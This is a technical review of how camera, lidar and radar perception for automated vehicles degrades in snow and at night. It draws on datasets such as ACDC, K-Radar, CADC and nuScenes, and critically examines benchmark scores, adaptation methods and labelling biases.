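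Drivers on snow-covered roads rely on delineators, the metre-high posts at the roadside, and Gamerdinger and colleagues tested software that does the same. It detects the posts, fits a curve through them and shifts the curve half a metre inward to get the edge of the lane. Two standard camera detectors trained on summer data scored 0.58 in summer but 0.00 in snow, where the white posts blend in. Training on snow data raised their scores to 0.73 and 0.74 on snow-covered roads. When the test also included falling snow, they dropped to 0.09 and 0.12, even though the training data had included it, while two lidar detectors stayed above 0.7. The detectors may do worse with real posts than with the simulated ones used here, since ploughs can bury real posts.

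There is much less evidence on drivable area. Gamerdinger and colleagues mention earlier work on segmenting snow-covered roads, but its dataset had only 400 images.

### Snow, slush and salt on the lens

A very small piece of ice can block part of a camera's view. The CADC cameras have a focal length of 3.5 mm at f/8, so light enters through an opening 3.5 / 8 ≈ 0.44 mm wide. Anything wider than that on the front glass can block all the light from some direction. With this camera's field of view, a 1 mm piece of ice on the glass 5 mm in front of the opening would black out a patch about 57 pixels wide and dim a patch about 150 pixels wide. A pedestrian 15 metres away is 57 pixels tall and would fit inside the black patch.

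A flake in the air hides an object for a frame or two, and tracking software can bridge the gap. Ice on the lens moves with the car, so it blocks the same part of every frame. An object on a collision course stays at a nearly constant angle from a car driving straight ahead, so the ice can hide it until impact. Opaque slush hides every object behind it at once. A thin film of dried salt scatters light across the image, and detection fails first for small and distant objects, especially against low sun or headlights.

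*WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from wide-angle cameras, points out that the front camera usually sits behind the windshield, where the wipers can clear its view, but the cameras around the body are exposed. The dataset includes 5,000 images with outlines around the soiled regions. The usual remedy is a nozzle, and *SoildNet* (2019) describes a system that sprays warm water from a separate tank, which needs refilling. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) also mentions ultrasonic cleaning. In *SoilingNet* (2019), a soiling detector can trigger the cleaning or lower the confidence of the affected image regions, so the car can still use the clean ones.

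Park and colleagues sorted the 58 drives in K-Radar by the state of the camera image. The image was clean in 21 drives and partly blocked in 28. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog blocked it so completely that no object was visible. The team sought out bad weather, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary winter driving, but they show that a camera can lose sight of everything on real roads.

### Snowbanks and covered cars

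A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the network has to infer it from clues such as an object's apparent size and the point where it meets the road. Snow changes both. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall is 40 metres away. If it carries 20 cm of snow on its roof, a network that relies on height will place it at 35 metres. If a snowbank hides its lowest 50 cm instead, the network will place it at 60 metres, which is the more dangerous error. The distance estimate therefore fails before detection does, as the detector may still draw a box around the visible part of the car.

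Snowbanks also narrow the road and move traffic away from the marked lanes. *Boreas* notes that most self-driving vehicles rely on highly accurate maps, so this is a problem for maps as well as networks. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares lidar recordings from October and January at the same places in Finland. In January, snow hid the left lane marking at a highway exit, but the snowbanks on both sides stood out clearly enough to estimate the width of the road.

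A coat of snow may even make cars easier for lidar to detect. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) labelled 30,104 cars in WADS scans and tested five detectors trained only on clear-weather data. They sorted the scans by the number of points that came from snowflakes. Average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors, and it also rose on CADC. In heavier snow, the cars were no closer but returned more laser points (correlation 0.82 with snowfall). Yang and Bos suggest that snow scatters the laser beam in all directions, whereas glossy paint deflects a slanting beam away from the sensor, and that snow also makes the car larger. Their controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles supports both ideas.

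The trend's consistency across five detectors makes it look better supported than it is, because all five processed the same scans, and scans from one storm share streets and parked cars. Yang and Bos also do not establish whether flakes close to a car are counted as part of it.

### Lidar and radar in snowfall

Lidar times the echo of each laser pulse. A snowflake near the sensor returns its own echo, which appears as a point in empty air. The flake also blocks some of the pulse's light, so the sensor may miss a faint object behind it. Yang and Bos's filter classifies an average of 9% of the points in their WADS scans as snow, with a maximum of 28%. In CADC the average is 7%.

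Filters can remove snowflakes from lidar data because flakes usually appear as isolated points. The DSOR filter of Kurup and Bos calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and removes the point if this exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to grow with range because the laser beams spread apart. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a solid wall are 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 26 cm apart at 75 metres. Other filters also use the strength of the echo, which is generally low for flakes.

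A distant post or pedestrian may also return only a few scattered points. *IDSOR* (2026) shows a level crossing where DSOR removed the signal towers, and proposes a filter that uses both echo strength and distance to keep them. A newer approach, used in *LIORNet* (2026), is to train a network to recognise flakes without human labels. CADC has no labels for individual flakes, so researchers who want to score a filter directly need WADS or their own recordings.

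Whether filtering helps the detector depends on the amount of snow. In Yang and Bos's tests, removing flakes raised AP by an average of 6.7% on WADS but barely raised it on CADC. Their CADC detectors had trained on other scans from that dataset, which may have made the filter less necessary.

Training data seem to matter more. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a detector trained on KITTI, a German clear-weather dataset, scored 6.8 on cars in CADC, and one trained on CADC itself scored 47.9. For pedestrians the scores were 11.2 and 41.6. Snow can't explain all of this gap, because KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and CADC's has 32, and Canadian cars are larger. Training on both datasets gave only 32.6 on cars, which also suggests that the datasets differ in more than weather.

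Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, thousands of times longer than lidar's, and dry snowflakes scatter its signal only weakly. But its resolution is much coarser than a camera's. The radar of Bijelic and colleagues resolves 1 degree, or 1.3 metres at a distance of 75 metres, where one pixel of the example camera covers 7.5 cm. A pedestrian beside a parked car may therefore merge with it in the radar data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists snow and ice on the radar's cover as a cause of signal loss, and wet slush absorbs far more of the signal than dry snow.

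*RADE-Net* (2026) compares sensors on K-Radar by the AP of 3D boxes around sedans. The table gives one network for each combination.

| Sensors | Network | Normal weather | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar | Voxel-RCNN | 81.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar | VPFNet | 81.2 | 36.9 |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9 | 44.5 |
| Camera and radar | DPFT | 55.7 | 50.5 |

Lidar is far better in normal weather and worse in heavy snow. This seems to conflict with the rising scores reported by Yang and Bos, especially as lidar also did better in K-Radar's light snow (54.8) than in its heavy snow. Snow on the sensor or the choice of streets could explain the difference. K-Radar's 58 drives are spread over seven kinds of weather, so too few are in heavy snow to settle the question.

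### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla is the best-known defender of camera-only designs and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Cameras are cheap, have by far the finest resolution, and can read signs and lane markings designed for human eyes. The strongest argument for using only cameras is that when two sensors conflict, the software has to decide which one to use, and if it often decides wrongly, the second sensor makes the car worse.

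The older results of Bijelic and colleagues support this argument. In snow or rain, their camera-only detector reached an AP of 74.4. AVOD, an established method for combining camera and lidar, reached only 51.9, and a network that simply stacked the data from all sensors reached 73.7. Their own network reached 83.7, although it had trained only on clear weather. It measures how much detail each sensor delivers in each part of the scene and gives more weight to those that deliver more.

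Adding a blocked camera to a lidar-radar detector can make it less accurate. Defenders of sensor fusion argue that cameras, lidar and radar fail for different reasons, and lidar and radar did still work in the nine K-Radar drives with a completely blocked camera, where a camera-only car would have had no usable images. L4DR, a detector that uses lidar and radar, reached an AP of 59.0 in those drives, measured on boxes seen from above. When Park and colleagues added the blocked camera in the ordinary way, AP fell to 55.6. A weaker lidar-radar detector fell from 38.8 to 25.4.

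Their remedy is a map that estimates the reliability R of each part of the image, from 0 to 1. The network multiplies the camera's features by 0.2 + 0.8R, so a fully blocked region keeps a fifth of its strength. To train the map, they labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or blocked, and compared the camera's features with those from lidar and radar at the same spots. With this map, L4DR returned to 59.0 on the blocked drives. In heavy snow overall, it reached 60.4, compared with 53.8 without a camera. For full 3D boxes the gain in heavy snow was much smaller, from 37.0 to 37.8. (Park and colleagues require an IoU of 0.5, apparently stricter than the threshold behind the *RADE-Net* scores.)

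A map of this kind has to learn from explicit labels. When Park and colleagues trained the map only to improve detection, L4DR's AP over all weather fell from 78.6 to 76.4. The full system is also slow. It runs at 4.2 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres between frames.

These results favour fusion in snow, provided the software can discount a bad sensor. Radar seems the more valuable addition in heavy snow, judging by the *RADE-Net* comparison. A camera-only manufacturer can reply that a car with a blocked lens should clean it or stop, and that a camera with a clean lens does well in light snow. It is still unclear how much better fusion is than a good modern camera-only system, because Park and colleagues compare only combinations of sensors. The K-Radar scores may also overstate performance in unfamiliar weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection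 via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many evaluations of lidar-radar fusion train and test on the same weather categories.

All of these fusion scores are for cars. Pedestrians reflect radar much more weakly and return far fewer laser points, so the gain from fusion could be quite different for them.

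## How much accuracy is lost, and how much training recovers

ACDC allows a more direct comparison of night and snow than most datasets because its images of both come from one camera and one country and are labelled with one set of classes. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it in Switzerland over several days, mainly in cities but also on highways and in the countryside. They labelled 4,006 images: 1,006 from night and 1,000 each from fog, rain and snow. Each recording has only one of these conditions, so no image shows snow at night. The snow images may show falling snow, lying snow or both. The team kept only stretches with intense conditions and picked complex, varied scenes by hand, so the scenes are probably harder than those on an ordinary winter commute.

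For every recording, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight and used GPS to find the matching daylight image for each frame. Annotators consulted the daylight image to label regions they could not identify in the adverse-condition image. They used the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a network trained on Cityscapes can run on ACDC unchanged. The images are divided into 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and no location appears in more than one part.

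### What day-trained networks lose

The table gives the mIoU of four segmentation networks on the ACDC test images, first after training on Cityscapes and then after training on all of ACDC's training images. The results date from 2021.

| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
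| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

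HRNet, the newest of the four, has a quoted mIoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. On ACDC, the day-trained version scores 35.1% in snow and only 20.6% at night, and the night score is about a quarter of the Cityscapes one. Training on ACDC raises the snow score to 76.3% and the night score to 65.3%.

The clear-weather ranking also reverses. Among day-trained networks, the older RefineNet beats HRNet by 8 points over all conditions on ACDC, and DeepLabv2, which scores only 65.1% on Cityscapes, beats it by almost 3. After training on ACDC, HRNet leads again, 20 points ahead of DeepLabv2. HRNet has the highest Cityscapes score of these four networks, but it is the worst of them on snowy roads unless it is also trained on snow images.

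Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet has enough capacity to learn details of Cityscapes that don't hold elsewhere. To test this, they trained it on both datasets together, and it reached 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. One network can therefore handle clear and adverse images about as well as two separate ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the day-trained networks also came from different research groups that used different training procedures.

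Two other networks show the same reversal in instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. HTC beats the simpler Mask R-CNN after training on ACDC, with an AP of 23.0 against 20.7, but loses by 5.9 to 8.8 when both are trained on Cityscapes. Training data changes the gap between networks even more in panoptic segmentation, which combines pixel classes with separate objects. In snow, Panoptic-DeepLab and Mask2Former score 55.1 and 58.6 when trained on ACDC, but 1.6 and 42.0 when trained on Cityscapes.

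### Weather, camera or country

Part of this drop comes from the change of country and camera rather than the weather. ACDC was recorded in Switzerland with a GoPro action camera, so even images taken there on a clear day are a domain shift for a network trained on Cityscapes.

Sakaridis and colleagues labelled 1,503 of the matching clear-day pictures for the extended version of ACDC (2024), so this shift can be measured. The day-trained DeepLabv2 scores 65.1% on Cityscapes and 51.7% on these clear Swiss images, a loss of 13.4 points before any bad weather or darkness. Subtracting those 13.4 points from the total loss in each condition gives a rough estimate of that condition's effect, in percentage points of mIoU.

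| Condition | Total loss from Cityscapes | Loss from clear ACDC images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 31.6 | 18.2 |
| Night | 35.0 | 21.6 |
| Rain | 20.6 | 7.2 |
| Snow | 24.9 | 11.5 |

By this estimate, night itself causes about three fifths of the loss at night, and snow itself causes slightly less than half of the loss in snow. The night estimate is more reliable because the team mounted the camera in front of the windshield for night and clear recordings, but behind it for fog, rain and snow, so part of the loss in snow may come from the glass. The clear test images also cover routes from all four conditions, not only the night or snow routes.

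The same data help separate two effects of bad weather. Snow may look unfamiliar to a network, which training can fix, or it may hide information that no training can restore. In the table below, "own labels" means that the network was trained on clear ACDC images for the clear test and on adverse ones for the adverse test. SegFormer is a more recent segmentation network.

| Network and training | Clear ACDC | Adverse ACDC | Difference |
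| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 |
| DeepLabv2, own labels | 62.5 | 55.3 | 7.2 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 68.4 | 56.8 | 11.6 |
| SegFormer, own labels | 72.4 | 67.8 | 4.6 |

Training with suitable labels cuts the accuracy gap between clear and adverse images by half or more. The remaining gap of 5 to 7 points would probably be larger if the networks had trained on equal numbers of each, because they had 1,600 adverse images and only 800 clear ones.

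Training recovers more of the lost accuracy in snow than at night. For DeepLabv2, training with labels reduces the loss in snow from 11.5 points to 5.4, but the loss at night only from 21.6 to 17.2. A network could learn to correct much of what it gets wrong in snow, whereas night images lack much of the information it needs. A stronger network may extract more from the same dark pixels, so the 17-point loss is not a fixed limit.

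Day-trained detectors seem to lose no accuracy in ACDC's snow when the camera and country stay the same. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, has an average precision (AP) of 25.9 on the clear Swiss images, 14.4 at night and 29.2 in snow (at an IoU threshold of 0.5). Another detector, FCOS, scores 26.3, 14.4 and 28.4. The snow scores may be higher only because those images contain larger or nearer objects. But the result fits the observation that dark clothes and cars stand out against white, and it suggests that snow on the ground in daylight mainly makes the road harder to find.

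Sakaridis and colleagues also trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four. Each column of the table shows the results for one network, labeled by its training images, and each row is a test condition.

| Test condition | Cityscapes network | Fog network | Night network | Rain network | Snow network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
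| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Every network trained on ACDC scores higher than the one trained on Cityscapes in every row of the table, even in weather the ACDC network was not trained on. Training on 400 fog images raises the snow score by 17.1 points, and training on snow images raises it by 28.5, so 60% of the gain requires no snow images. Some of that 60% must come from training on GoPro images of Swiss streets, and some from features that fog and snow share, such as low contrast and a grey sky. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because the table includes no network trained on the clear ACDC images.

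Sakaridis and colleagues conclude from these numbers that networks trained at night cope better with other conditions than the reverse. The raw scores do fit this conclusion, but every network scores low at night, including the one trained at night. Dividing each score by that of the network trained on the test condition gives a fairer comparison. The night network then reaches 76% of the rain network's score in rain, and the rain network reaches 78% of the night network's score at night. The corresponding figures for night and snow are 70% and 64%. Only fog shows a large asymmetry, with 85% and 69%.

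### Day-trained detectors in 2026

Mahin and colleagues repeated this kind of test with more recent detectors, all trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. YOLOv8n is a small, fast version of the YOLO detector, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m are medium-sized versions, and DETR uses a transformer architecture.

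| Detector | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Robustness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 | 0.69 |

All five detectors lose at least half of their clear-weather score at night, and DETR loses the most, 62.9%. In snow, they lose 16% to 24%. Night was also much harder than snow for the older detectors.

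Two measures summarise the results:

loss = max(0, (clear − adverse) / clear) × 100

robustness index = (mean of the four adverse scores) / clear

The loss formula takes a maximum with zero, so every improvement becomes a loss of zero. Faster R-CNN scores 7% higher in fog than in clear weather, but its published loss is 0.00%. Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so the two test sets must differ in more than weather. BDD100K's clear images probably contain more small or hidden objects than ACDC's fog images. If ACDC's scenes are generally easier for a detector, the losses at night and in snow understate the effect of those conditions. In the segmentation results, the change of dataset instead makes the losses look larger.

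The robustness index includes the fog improvement in full, which raises Faster R-CNN's index from 0.71 to 0.80. That puts it in the category "moderately robust", although it finds and places objects only half as well at night as by day. The index is a ratio, so it also favours detectors with a low clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, but YOLO11m has a higher mAP in every condition, including night. For a car, the mAP at night matters more than its ratio to the daytime mAP.

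The average over four classes also gives a few large vehicles a lot of influence. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's AP at night falls by 22% for cars and 35% for people, but by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. Those 79 buses and trucks are under 3% of all labelled objects but account for 73% of the drop in its mAP. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks, so finding 5 more would have doubled its recall for that class. The loss for people is better supported because it is based on more examples, and it is still serious. The share of labelled people the detector found fell from 55% to 36%.

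The rain results are also questionable because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but ACDC has only 1,000, and the labels for half of those are not public. Their fog, snow and night sets each contain 487 to 496 images, about as many as have public labels. Either the rain count is wrong or the set includes repeated images or images from elsewhere. Rain makes up a quarter of the robustness index, so this problem affects the index too.

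The comparison between types of detector is also weak. Mahin and colleagues gave DETR the same 100 passes through the training images and the same learning rate as the YOLO detectors. DETR usually needs longer training, and its clear-weather mAP of 28.0 suggests that it had not finished learning. They also trained each detector only once, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance.

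The ranking by clear-weather score mostly holds in this study. Only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8n swap places in the average over ACDC, and the two medium YOLO versions are best both by day and at night. Rankings can therefore reverse, as in the 2021 results, but they don't always. A reversal seems most likely when the networks differ a lot in design or training, and least likely among versions of the same detector.

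### Labels from the condition itself

The most reliable way to recover accuracy is to train on labelled images from the same condition. HRNet's score at night rises from 20.6% to 63.2% with 400 labelled night images, and its score in snow rises from 35.1% to 70.2% with 400 labelled snow images. Training on all four conditions together raises these scores to 65.3% and 76.3%. Over all of ACDC, a single HRNet trained on all four conditions reaches 75.0%, compared with 70.9% for four specialised HRNets with the right one chosen for each test image. The other networks gain less from the combined training, but none does worse overall, so a car does not need to switch networks when it starts to snow.

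However, annotators needed an average of 3.3 hours to label each ACDC image, about twice as long as for a Cityscapes image. Sakaridis and colleagues measured how DeepLabv2's score depends on the number of labels.

| Labelled ACDC images | Annotation time | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (trained on Cityscapes) | – | 38.0 |
| 100 | 330 hours | 47.1 |
| 200 | 660 hours | 49.3 |
| 1,600 | 5,280 hours | 55.3 |

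The first 100 images bring more than half of the total gain. After that, each doubling of the number of images adds about 2 points. If this trend continued, the next 2 points would take another 1,600 images and 5,280 hours of work.

Some classes stay difficult even with labels. The next table shows the IoU of the DeepLabv3+ networks, each trained and tested on a single condition.

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
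| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Sidewalk | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Car | 83.8 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Truck | 69.3 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 61.7 |
| Traffic sign | 71.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 74.5 |

Accuracy on roads and sidewalks is lowest in snow, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to the two looking alike when covered. Accuracy on people is highest in snow, probably because they contrast with the background, and lowest in fog, where distant figures are small and faint.

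Segmentation scores for traffic signs are much lower at night than in any other condition, but the camera-and-lidar system that Lazar and colleagues tested missed fewer signs at night. This difference may be partly because segmentation scores count the pixels of every labelled sign in a single image, including signs that no headlight reaches.

The 8.3% score for trucks at night is very unreliable. Mahin and colleagues' count implies that ACDC's public night images contain only about 22 trucks, so the network had very few examples to learn from. In a parallel experiment with DeepLabv2, training on night labels lowered the truck score from 11.9% to 2.7%. If the 8.3% had matched the truck score in snow, the network's mIoU at night would be almost 3 points higher.

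### Adaptation without labels

Recording a snowy street from a car is cheap, but labelling the images is expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant to avoid that expense by training on labelled images from clear conditions and unlabelled images from the new condition.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods in 2021, all based on DeepLabv2. Without adaptation, the day-trained network scored 38.0%. Six of the methods lowered this to between 32.7% and 37.7%. CLAN raised it only to 39.0%, and FDA raised it to 45.7%, which was still worse than training on 100 labelled images. When the team adapted a separate network to each condition, FDA was the only one of seven methods to improve the score in snow, from 40.2% to 46.9%. At night it raised the score from 30.1% to 37.1%.

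FDA is one of the simplest of these methods. It uses a Fourier transform to split each image into coarse and fine patterns, then replaces the strength of the coarsest patterns in a labelled Cityscapes image with values from an unlabelled ACDC image. The result looks roughly like a German street in ACDC's light, and the original labels still fit because no objects have moved.

Several of the other methods rely on self-training, in which the network labels the new images itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. This works if those labels are mostly right, but if the network confidently mistakes a white sky for something else, self-training reinforces the mistake. That may be what happened to MRNet, whose IoU for sky fell from 44.2% to 5.0% even as its IoU for people rose from 43.1% to 47.8%. Its mIoU fell by 2 points, but a driver might well prefer the adapted version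 because it is more accurate on people.

Adapted detectors also improve on some classes and get worse on others. MIC, a newer method that hides parts of the image during training so the network must rely on context, raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 20.8 to 25.9. The AP for people rose from 22.8 to 40.0, well above the 28.7 of a detector trained on ACDC's labels, but the AP for buses fell from 19.6 to 8.2. When a detector labels its own training images, it learns from far more examples of common objects than of rare ones.

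Adaptation has improved a lot since 2021. In the extended comparison of 2024, the best methods reach 70.4% on ACDC, compared with 56.8% for the day-trained SegFormer and 67.8% for a SegFormer trained on ACDC's labels. Adaptation without ACDC's labels can beat training with them because the adapted networks also train on the labelled Cityscapes images and use techniques that the plain SegFormer lacks. Adaptation also comes out ahead on the clear Swiss images, where the best adapted network scores 78.1% and the one trained on their labels scores 72.4%. The gap between the best adapted scores on clear and adverse images is a better measure of progress, and it is still nearly 8 points.

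The matching clear pictures offer another way to adapt. Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023), in *BTSeg*, train a network on both pictures of the same place and penalise differences between its internal features. For 256 features and groups of 32 image pairs, they calculate the correlation C_ij between feature i in the clear picture and feature j in the adverse one, and minimise

Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij² (the second sum over i ≠ j), with λ ≈ 1/256.

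The first sum makes each feature respond to the scene rather than the weather, and the second keeps different features from duplicating each other. A car in one picture will usually be missing from the other, so the method leaves out moving objects when it averages the features. It also trains on segmentation labels, which Künzel and colleagues generated for the clear pictures only, using another network trained on Cityscapes. They report the best result at the time among methods that use such pairs.

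This approach requires driving every route twice and aligning the pictures. Künzel and colleagues discarded 18% of ACDC's 1,600 training pairs as unsuitable.

Some of the gain from any adaptation method comes from adapting to the camera and country rather than the weather. GCMA, another method in the 2021 comparison, adapts to Dark Zurich, an earlier set of Swiss images taken from day to night, which is not a snow dataset. GCMA scores 42.9% at night, against 29.0% for the day-trained RefineNet, and 53.8% in snow, against 43.3%. A manufacturer that trains on images from its own cameras in its own markets already has this part of the gain, so it should expect less from adaptation than the ACDC results suggest.

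### Synthetic weather

A third option is to add computer-generated weather to labelled images taken in clear conditions. The existing labels can be reused, and developers can choose how heavy the snow or rain is.

Early results on ACDC were poor. In real fog, SFSU, a network trained on Cityscapes images with added fog, scored 45.6%, slightly lower than RefineNet, which was trained on the original images and scored 46.4%. CMAda, which combined added fog with unlabelled photographs of real fog around Zurich, reached 51.2%. Several detection methods developed for the same artificial fog also brought little or no improvement on ACDC, which Sakaridis and colleagues take as a sign that artificial fog still differs from real fog.

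*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) presents a more realistic method that adds wet surfaces as well as falling rain. Training with these images raised the mIoU of a Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC from 35.5% to 39.3%. This 3.8-point gain is useful but far smaller than the gains from real labels. Unlike HRNet's joint training on two real datasets, it also slightly lowered accuracy in clear weather, with mIoU on Cityscapes falling from 71.6% to 70.3%.

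The paper also checks how realistic its artificial rain is by running a detector on it. At high intensity, the artificial rain lowers AP to about the level measured on ACDC's real rain. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the artificial rain is added to Cityscapes images, where the camera and streets resemble those in the detector's training data, whereas ACDC's camera and streets are new. The artificial rain therefore probably lowers AP more than real rain would.

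Synthetic weather provides a clear version of exactly the same image, which real recordings cannot. *LiDSeg* (2026) trains its network to reconstruct the clear image from an artificially foggy one while it learns to segment. The part that reconstructs the image is needed only during this training. It is not used when the network goes on to train on ACDC, whose clear images show the same place at another time, with different traffic.

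There is much less evidence about synthetic snow and darkness. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that training on simulated snow greatly improved lane detection, but they also tested on simulated snow. Judging by the rain and fog results, such gains would probably be smaller on real roads. Snow is probably harder to add than rain because it changes the shape of the scene as well as its colour, burying kerbs and narrowing the road.

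### Large pretrained models and the remaining gap

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that training on labelled images from adverse conditions helps more than using a better network trained only in clear conditions, because the older DeepLabv2, trained on ACDC, scored 55.3% and beat every network trained on other datasets. SegFormer has since overturned this conclusion by scoring 56.8% after training only on Cityscapes, with no labelled images of night or snow.

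Part of the improvement since 2021 comes from the networks' design and part from their training before they see any driving data. The newest segmentation networks often start from a large vision model such as DINOv2 or DINOv3, which has learned general visual features from an enormous number of unlabelled photographs. Those photographs almost certainly include snow and darkness, so a network built on such a model is not strictly day-trained, even if all its driving labels come from clear days. *ICM* (2026) combines DINOv3 with MIC and a further adaptation technique. It reports an mIoU on ACDC more than 1.9 points above earlier adaptation methods, and the best or second-best IoU in 14 of 19 classes.

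Pretraining does not replace driving labels, however. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests models pretrained on captioned photographs, which lets them look for classes by name. After training on only 7 of the Cityscapes classes, six of these models score between 36.6% and 42.6% over all 19 classes on ACDC. They score 68% to 79% on cars, but only 7% to 28% on traffic lights and 0% to 15% on riders. Both the weather and most of the classes are unfamiliar in this test, so the scores do not show how much each lowers accuracy, and they are not comparable with the others in this section.

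ViT-Adapter, a large pretrained network trained on ACDC's labels, has the best score in the 2024 comparison. It reaches 78.4% on ACDC and 85.2% on Cityscapes, a gap of 6.8 points. HRNet's gap in 2021 was 5.4 points. Networks have become more accurate in all conditions, but even those trained with ACDC's labels are still less accurate in adverse conditions than in clear ones.

The 78.4% is an average over all four conditions, and the night score is very likely well below it. Mask2Former has a similar segmentation score to ViT-Adapter in the same comparison, 77.3%, and its panoptic version has separate results for each condition. The panoptic version scores 58.6 in snow and 39.4 at night when trained on ACDC, compared with 42.0 in snow and 19.9 at night when trained only on Cityscapes. Training on ACDC nearly doubles the night score but still leaves it slightly below the snow score of the model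 trained only on Cityscapes.

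## How labels and averages hide the hardest cases

A pedestrian in a dark coat on a snowy night affects a detector's published score only if somebody recorded the scene, picked it for the dataset and drew a box around the pedestrian, and the scoring rules count that box. Hard cases drop out at each stage, and the score averages the rest with thousands of easier ones.

### Choosing the scenes

BDD100K's reputation for varied weather and light fits its detection images, about 40% of which show night, much better than its segmentation images. Sakaridis and colleagues checked the 10,000 segmentation images by hand and found only 1,346 in fog, darkness, rain or snow: 765 with snow, 345 at night, 213 with rain and 23 with fog. If a network got half as many pixels right at night as by day, its accuracy over all 10,000 images would fall by less than 2%. The four counts add up to 1,346, so each image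 is counted under only one condition, and the counts don't show how many of the night images also have snow. ACDC deliberately leaves out images of snow at night.

Selection can also make a dataset harder than ordinary driving. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues started with 15 hours of recordings, made at an average of 16 km/h, and kept 5.5 hours with dense traffic, rare objects or dangerous situations such as jaywalking. Night accounts for 11.6% of the labelled frames and rain for 19.4%. They report that the night scenes contain very few objects, so night has an even smaller share of the labelled objects. They planned their drives for sun, rain and clouds, but not for snow.

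In their supplementary material, they compare the mAP of three detectors in rain and at night with their mAP on the whole validation set.

| Detector | Sensor | Change in rain | Change at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OFT | camera | −10% | −55% |
| MonoDIS | camera | +3% | −58% |
| PointPillars | lidar | −6% | −36% |

The two camera detectors lose more than half of their mAP at night, which the overall score barely reflects. Part of this loss may come from rare classes, because nuScenes sets a class's AP to zero if the detector finds less than 10% of its objects. This can easily happen when the night scenes contain few of them. The rain results probably understate the effect of rain, because the team tagged every scene with drops on the windshield as rainy, even if no rain was falling.

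These choices affect more than one leaderboard. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets and traces its influence on many later ones.

### Labelling what nobody can see

Annotators who work from camera images can label only what they can see. Suppose that 100 pedestrians are in view by day and another 100 at night. By day, annotators label 98 of them and the detector finds 90 of those, for a measured recall of 92%. At night, annotators label only 70 and the detector finds 56 of those, for a measured recall of 80%. If the detector also misses everyone the annotators missed, its true recall is 90% by day and 56% at night, a drop of 34 percentage points rather than the measured 12. If it does find someone the annotators missed, the benchmark counts that detection as a false alarm.

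Wrong labels also distort benchmark scores. BDD100K's annotators used the same procedure for night and bad weather as for clear days, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the resulting ground truth unreliable, with severe errors. When an annotator labels a dark sidewalk as road, a network scores higher for repeating the mistake than for recognising the sidewalk. Training on such labels teaches networks to make the same mistake.

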